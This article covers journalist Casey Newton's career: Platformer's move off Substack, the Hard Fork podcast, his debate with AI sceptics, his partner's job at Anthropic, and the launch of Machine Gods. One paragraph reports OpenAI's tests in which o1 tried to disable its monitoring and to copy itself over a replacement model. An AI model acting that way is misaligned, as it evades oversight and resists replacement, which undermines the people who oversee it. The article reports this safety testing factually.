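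Newton announced that week that Platformer would move to Ghost, an open-source publishing system run by a nonprofit. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) highlighted a passage in which he wrote, "We didn't ask Substack to solve racism." He had wanted Substack to be an easy place to do business and to commit to not funding hate movements or speeding their growth.

Ghost was not obviously stricter than Substack. Anyone, including Nazis, can install its software without permission. Platformer used the company's paid hosting service, Ghost Pro, whose written rules were so brief that the podcast hosts Evelyn Douek and Alex Stamos compared them to Substack's early ones. Ghost's chief executive, John O'Nolan, persuaded Newton on a video call, telling him that Nazis were not allowed on Ghost Pro and that the company removed any it saw. Ghost also had no social network that could show Platformer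 alongside Nazi publications. Newton expected someone to start a Nazi blog on Ghost just to annoy him, and said he would then argue that Ghost was only infrastructure. That argument is consistent with his case against Substack, but it depends on Ghost remaining a fairly simple product.

### What leaving Substack and X cost

Platformer had benefited from the features Newton objected to. Of its 170,000 free subscribers in January 2024, 70,000 had joined in 2023, according to Quartz, and Newton accepted that Substack's tools had helped bring them in. In September 2023 he had called Substack's recommendations probably the best feature the company ever shipped. The tools had not changed much a year later, but he had learned a good deal about the company and was writing about "the dark pattern of Substack's growth hacks".

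In a post on the year after the move, Platformer (2024) reported 190,196 subscribers, about 35,000 more than the year before. Roughly 15,000 of the new subscribers had arrived before the move. Far fewer people were trying the newsletter for a month at $10. Newton suspected this was partly because Substack already had so many readers' card details, though he had also broken less news that year. Those who did subscribe were more likely to stay, and monthly subscriber losses fell from 4.19% to 2.7%. He postponed hiring another reporter until he could see how the move had affected his income.

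Platformer's revenue rose by about 11%, which Newton presented as a success. He noted that part of the rise came from no longer paying Substack's 10%. Over a full year, keeping all subscription revenue instead of 90% of it would raise income by 11% without any new readers. Platformer left Substack partway through the year, so it saved less than that, but it also had almost $100,000 of new advertising. Readers' payments were therefore probably flat or falling. Newton also had to pay Ghost and another company, Outpost, for services that Substack had included, though these bills came to less than Substack's share had. His staff took over customer service.

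Newton also stopped posting to X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, because he thought it had dismantled its moderation and filled with hate speech. This was a serious loss for Platformer, which had once depended on the site. In 2021 he had written, only half joking, that tweets were the only way a Substack newsletter grew. He moved to Threads, Meta's rival network, and expected that other reporters would eventually wish they had done the same.

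In the year to September 2025, the free list grew by only about 10,000. Newton mostly blamed himself, because revenue followed scoops and he had published fewer of them. But he wrote that it would be "dishonest to suggest" that quitting the two platforms had done no harm. His figures don't show how much each cause contributed, especially since the big growth of 2023 came during Musk's takeover of Twitter, a story that would have been hard to match on any platform.

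### From social platforms to AI

Newton began writing more about cryptocurrency and AI in 2022, when news about social networks slowed after Donald Trump left office. He later admitted he had been "way too credulous" about Axie Infinity, a cryptocurrency game. In September 2024 he predicted that a second Trump victory would make content moderation his main subject again, and that a Kamala Harris victory would let him focus on AI. Trump won, but a year later Newton was turning to AI. He wrote that platforms' speech policies often seemed irrelevant because the companies were so eager to please the president. Meta had rewritten its rules without consulting most of the staff who worked on them. AI companies still seemed open to pressure from journalists, particularly over chatbots and mental health. By November 2026 Platformer listed AI first among the subjects it covered.

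AI was also changing the value of what he sold. In April 2026 Newton divided Platformer's work into original reporting, news analysis and collecting links, and argued that software had already made collecting links cheap. In January he had built an automated briefing that searched for stories overnight, and he judged it about as good at finding them as he was. He expected analysis to become cheap too. Chatbots had become better at explaining how news might affect competitors or regulators, and the executives and policy staff who read Platformer were likely to be among the first to use them for this.

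Newton conceded that chatbots still had much less authority than expert writers. He relied mostly on his own experience and gave no figures showing that readers had cancelled because of AI. *How one independent tech journalist is competing with AI* (Roush, 2026) quoted Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab, who pointed out that Platformer's readers use AI more than most. She expected writers on politics and business to face the same problem soon.

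In the new version, free subscribers still get one column a week. Paying subscribers also get a Thursday "reporter's notebook", with further stories when Newton has something to report. He no longer promises three columns a week. He dropped Side Quests, a long list of links at the end of each edition, because Techmeme did the job better. In 2025 he had estimated that he first saw at least 80% of his links on Techmeme. He kept Following, a section that summarises a few big stories and what prominent people think of them.

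AI was not the only reason for the change, and perhaps not the main one. It made more urgent a problem Newton had described in 2021, when he complained that every minute he spent reporting was a minute he was not writing. He cut the newsletter from four editions a week to three in 2022, partly to make time for reporting, and asked readers in 2025 whether they would mind if he took more days off to report. Since his first year, his own figures had suggested that scoops brought in subscribers and routine columns mostly did not. The change is risky because scoops are unpredictable and paying readers are now guaranteed only two editions a week, down from four when Platformer began.

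Newton called the redesign an experiment and said he might reverse it. Seven months later, in November 2026, Platformer still promised one free edition and at least one more for paying subscribers each week. Newton has not reported whether the redesign has brought in more subscribers or revenue.

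## Hard Fork, Machine Gods and the dispute over his AI coverage

Newton and Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, pitched Hard Fork in 2021 as a podcast about cryptocurrency. The name is a crypto term for a software change that splits a blockchain, the shared record of a currency's transactions, in two. The crypto boom was ending when the show launched in autumn 2022, and one of the first episodes was about the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) wrote that he was still haunted by the thought that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would have come on the show and "beguiled us" if they had started a little earlier. Platformer's About page dates his time as co-host from 2021, the year of the pitch, rather than from the launch.

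OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after Hard Fork launched. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests, and the hosts also interviewed teachers, students, doctors and academic researchers about how AI was changing their work. They tested companion chatbots and spent an afternoon in Google's robot lab. They were encouraged to keep going by the audience's response, as Newton wrote that "the more we talked about AI, the more people listened."

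### Questioning the executives and testing the products

In February 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed it on Hard Fork, according to *The Online Search Wars*, an episode of the Times's news podcast The Daily. Roose had early access to the chatbot and talked to it for two hours on Valentine's Day. He told The Ringer (2023) that it called itself Sydney and made romantic advances. The Times published the 10,000-word transcript. Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune, quoted Roose as saying the experience left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

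On the next Hard Fork episode, the hosts changed their minds. The Daily introduced it as a discussion of why the new Bing seemed more powerful, and more unsettling, than they had first believed. Two hours with the product had shown them more of this than an interview with two of the executives behind it.

A single conversation could not show how often Bing behaved this way, and many people ridiculed Roose for taking it so seriously. Newton thinks the conversation brought AI safety into the mainstream. He is not a neutral judge of his own show, but Fortune reported within days that Microsoft and OpenAI were hurrying to reassure the public.

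Both hosts have defended thinking aloud. Newton told Longform he was surprised that people "actually like to be a little bit confused". Roose said print articles feel definitive, while on a podcast he could admit he did not know what to make of something and come back to it in a month.

Some episodes covered safety research directly. In 2024 Anthropic researcher Josh Batson explained an experiment on the company's chatbot, Claude. His colleagues had found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, Claude brought up the bridge constantly. Methods like this might eventually let researchers detect dangerous tendencies in a model before it acts on them. Hard Fork billed the experiment as a major breakthrough in understanding language models. This somewhat overstated the result, since most of what happens inside them remained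 unexplained. In the same episode the hosts discussed OpenAI's decision to withdraw Newton's early access to a new voice assistant for safety reasons.

Altman returned in June 2025 for Hard Fork Live, the show's first recording in front of an audience. Nearly 700 people filled the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco to hear the hosts interview him and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. They discussed OpenAI's attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton called the discussion "spiky but ultimately revealing". The setting was awkward for everyone on stage because the Times had been suing OpenAI since 2023 for training its models on Times articles.

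Newton says that he and Roose asked AI executives from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. By September 2026 he had come to distrust the companies as spokesmen, but he believed much of their message. He wrote in Platformer that the leading labs "make for lousy messengers on AI safety" but that it would be foolish to ignore them. In another column he suggested listening to the industry's calls for a slowdown.

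### "The phony comforts of AI skepticism"

Newton had explained his reasons for that position in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference on AI's risks and future, and had noticed a gap between people who criticised AI from outside and people who worked on it. The outsiders, as he described them, believed that AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders believed that it was "real and dangerous". He agreed with the insiders.

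Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He admitted that investors sometimes misjudge an entire sector, as they had with crypto. He gave more weight to a file he kept of surprising uses of AI, and listed ten from that year. One system detected tuberculosis from a patient's voice, and another helped piece together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh.

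His evidence of danger was thinner. He cited Amazon's security chief, who had said that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. That figure covers all the attempts Amazon saw, so it does not show how much of the increase came from AI. Newton also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When o1 was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that its actions were monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. When it found memos saying that a newer model would replace it, it tried to copy itself over that model in 2% of cases. Newton pointed out that OpenAI had left o1 free to be devious, and thought the results were no reason to panic.

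Much of the essay was about Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a prominent critic of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Marcus had long argued that training these models on more data with more computing power would not produce AGI. Newton accused sceptics of staring at the floor of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus had once published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed, but GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Marcus replied by email that new models often learn the exact examples critics have published but still fail on slight variations.

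### The sceptics reply

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed that governments should regulate AI and prepare now for it to become more dangerous. But he objected to Newton associating him with the ideas that superintelligence might never arrive and that language models would soon go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had crashed. He believed that AGI would come, though not soon, and that language models would be one component of it.

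Marcus was right to complain. Newton acknowledged in the same essay that Marcus expected powerful AI to arrive and did not exactly say that AI was fake. Newton justified the association by saying that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who did think AI was fake, which is a poor reason to attribute their opinion to Marcus.

Marcus also rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous", because a system can be dangerous precisely when it works badly. Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who calls himself a fan of Newton's reporting, developed this point in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He distinguished technology that works as intended but has unexpected effects at scale from technology that institutions adopt despite its remaining flaws. His example of the latter was ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system sold to police. In 2012 the Times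 covered it partly as a privacy question, taking for granted that it worked. In 2024 the paper reported an audit that found it was wasting officers' time. By then police departments had spent millions of dollars on it. Karpf feared the same would happen if hospitals or government agencies replaced staff with AI that was not good enough.

Karpf also thought Newton was more forgiving of optimists' mistakes than of sceptics'. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars for a decade. Karpf wanted journalists to judge wrong predictions more harshly when powerful people made them, because those predictions attract money and influence policy.

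Others objected to Newton's division of the debate into two camps. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) summarised a response by the educator Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. In *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) wrote that Newton referred only vaguely to the dangers he claimed to take seriously. Newton named two dangers but gave them less space than his ten examples of what AI could do. Some readers sided with Newton, including Belshaw, who liked the essay because he thought many people who condemned AI had barely used it (*Anti-anti-AI sentiment*).

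Newton responded within days in a Platformer article, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still considered his framing fair.

Events have favoured Newton's view of what AI would be able to do. Marcus wrote in 2024 that he would bet a lot on language models reaching diminishing returns "now or very soon". By October 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, some of them in an afternoon. Marcus was partly right that any progress would probably need more than extra data and computing power, because AI companies also changed how they trained models to reason. These advances don't resolve Karpf's worry about institutions relying on AI for work it does badly, and better models may tempt institutions to rely on it more for such work.

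### The charge of boosterism

Listeners also complained more broadly that Hard Fork had drifted towards promoting the industry it covered. In July 2025 the hosts devoted a segment to this complaint and played recorded messages from their critics. One critic was Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine and has defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He wrote in the newsletter's *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against* that a Hard Fork producer had asked him for a short critique because people often criticised the show's "bullish" coverage.

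Merchant had already urged Newton and Roose to invite more guests who were critical of AI. Roose joked that he would agree if he could brand Merchant with the words "FEEL THE AGI", and Merchant accepted, provided he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT". Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a reply to Newton's 2024 essay, complained that sceptics are often left out of the conversation until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore.

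*Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, by the researcher Max Long, criticizes the show's AI coverage from a listener's perspective. Long started listening in late 2023 and learned a lot from the interviews with AI executives, but he gradually came to feel that the hosts were sure AGI was near and would benefit humanity. He thought they challenged only the industry's most outrageous claims and did not take AI's ethical and environmental harms seriously. In his account, they used the July segment to explain why their approach was right and accepted almost none of the criticism. He also noticed that most of the critics' points did not come up again.

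Long's view is one listener's impression, and nobody seems to have counted the show's guests or measured how it treated them. There is some evidence against his view. In April 2025, before the segment with the critics, the hosts spent part of the Hard Fork episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* discussing the idea that AI is an ordinary technology that would change society gradually. Newton was also worried about AI, and wrote in 2024 that a chief reason to criticise technology companies was that "they might actually succeed".

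Newton and his critics partly mean different things by boosterism. Newton can believe AI companies' forecasts without approving of the companies. His critics reply that the companies most need to be believed, since the prospect of AGI helps them raise money whether a journalist finds it thrilling or frightening. That is a reasonable concern about a show that regularly had executives as guests. But it does not make the forecasts wrong, and a reporter who played down real progress to avoid helping the companies would also mislead the audience.

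### A partner at Anthropic

Newton's partner began work as a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and the two became engaged in February 2026. Newton disclosed both facts in Platformer's *Ethics policy*, where he wrote that his partner had found and applied for the job independently and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship during the application process.

Under the policy, Newton's partner will not give him confidential information about the company or act as a source. The partner's work is outside Newton's main focus on products and policy. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton owns no individual stocks, apart from options in his former employer, Vox Media.

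Newton emails the disclosure to every new subscriber and links to it from Platformer's home page and every edition. He also puts a link at the top of any column that is mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column does not mention Anthropic. The wide scope makes sense because a harsh column about OpenAI could help Anthropic as much as a kind one about Anthropic. To remove the conflict, he would therefore have to stop covering AI altogether, which is now his main subject, rather than just leave Anthropic to other reporters.

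The safeguards disclose the conflict, but Newton still has a financial interest in how Anthropic does because his household relies partly on an Anthropic salary. The policy does not mention whether his partner owns Anthropic stock, which AI companies commonly give their engineers. Marriage would also make it harder to keep their finances separate, since spouses in California jointly own what either earns during the marriage unless they agree otherwise. Newton has invited readers to suggest improvements, and disclosing whether his partner owns stock would be a useful one.

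His best-known critics have focused on his opinions and paid little attention to these rules. Long came closest when he wrote that both hosts seemed "too close to, or even too invested in" their subject, but he did not mention Anthropic. His partner's job is unlikely to explain Newton's views on AI, because Newton published the 2024 essay a month before his partner started, although his partner may already have been applying by then.

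### Machine Gods

Hard Fork ended on 18 September 2026. Wikipedia gives a planned ending in August, but Newton published his farewell column on 17 September, the day before the final episode. He said that after years among Silicon Valley founders, he and Roose wanted to build something of their own. Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* that Roose left the Times and became a contributing writer at The Atlantic.

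The new show, Machine Gods, launched in the week of 19 October. Episodes come out on Wednesday and Friday mornings, although Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) described it as weekly. The first episode covered misbehaving AI agents, the government's response to them, and an imitation of Roose's new book, *The AGI Chronicles*, that was taking sales from the original on Amazon. In the second, the hosts interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. That choice of guests does not fit the charge of boosterism, though two episodes are too few to show whether the charge is fair.

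In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) called their approach "AI realism". They placed it between sceptics such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, who think language models have flaws that rule out superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to help AI spread as fast as possible. They promised to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, because the people giving them had "been right about a lot of things for a long time". But they did not want to be "doomer journalists", since purely panicked coverage leaves people feeling helpless, so they said they would also ask what could go right. They expected neither a certain dystopia nor the utopia that some boosters promise, and offered listeners "considered uncertainty".

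This describes the debate more fairly than Newton did in 2024. It attributes to the sceptics an argument they really make, and it adds the accelerationists, whom he had barely mentioned. But a position is not more accurate just because it falls between two extremes. The hosts also wrote that both camps' opinions reflect their self-interest, which raises the same question about the hosts, whose company will do better if people think AI is the most important story of the age, as Roose says it is.

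The hosts make the show through their own company, Machine Gods Media, an LLC. NPR (2026) called the deal a "major programming acquisition", but Newton described it as a partnership. NPR distributes the podcast through its app and podcast feeds, and plans to offer a radio version to its member stations in early 2027. Subscribers to NPR+, its paid service, can listen without sponsors' messages. The show is based in San Francisco, and one of its senior producers, Rachel Cohn, came from Hard Fork.

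Newton said he chose NPR because independent technology publications are tempted to "retreat behind a paywall or talk exclusively to insiders". Platformer does some of both, so Machine Gods could reach a much wider audience than the newsletter was designed for.

Newton and Roose raised money to start the company. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) named three supporters:

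- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also supported a fellow at Platformer;
- the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American charitable foundation;
- Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's organisation, which is also the majority owner of The Atlantic.

The hosts promised that funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions", but outsiders cannot yet test that promise because the show is less than two months old. The hosts plan to earn the rest of their income from advertising, live events and merchandise. None of the three funders is an AI company, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but Emerson's money creates a smaller one whenever the show discusses The Atlantic or its dealings with AI companies.

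The hosts also want to succeed on YouTube, which Newton called perhaps the most important media platform in the world. They blamed journalism's poor record there partly on recommendation algorithms that favour cheap, mass-produced videos, and partly on journalists' unwillingness to experiment. Newton founded Platformer partly to avoid relying on technology companies for traffic, but Machine Gods will rely on YouTube for part of its audience. YouTube's owner, Google, is one of the AI companies that Machine Gods covers.
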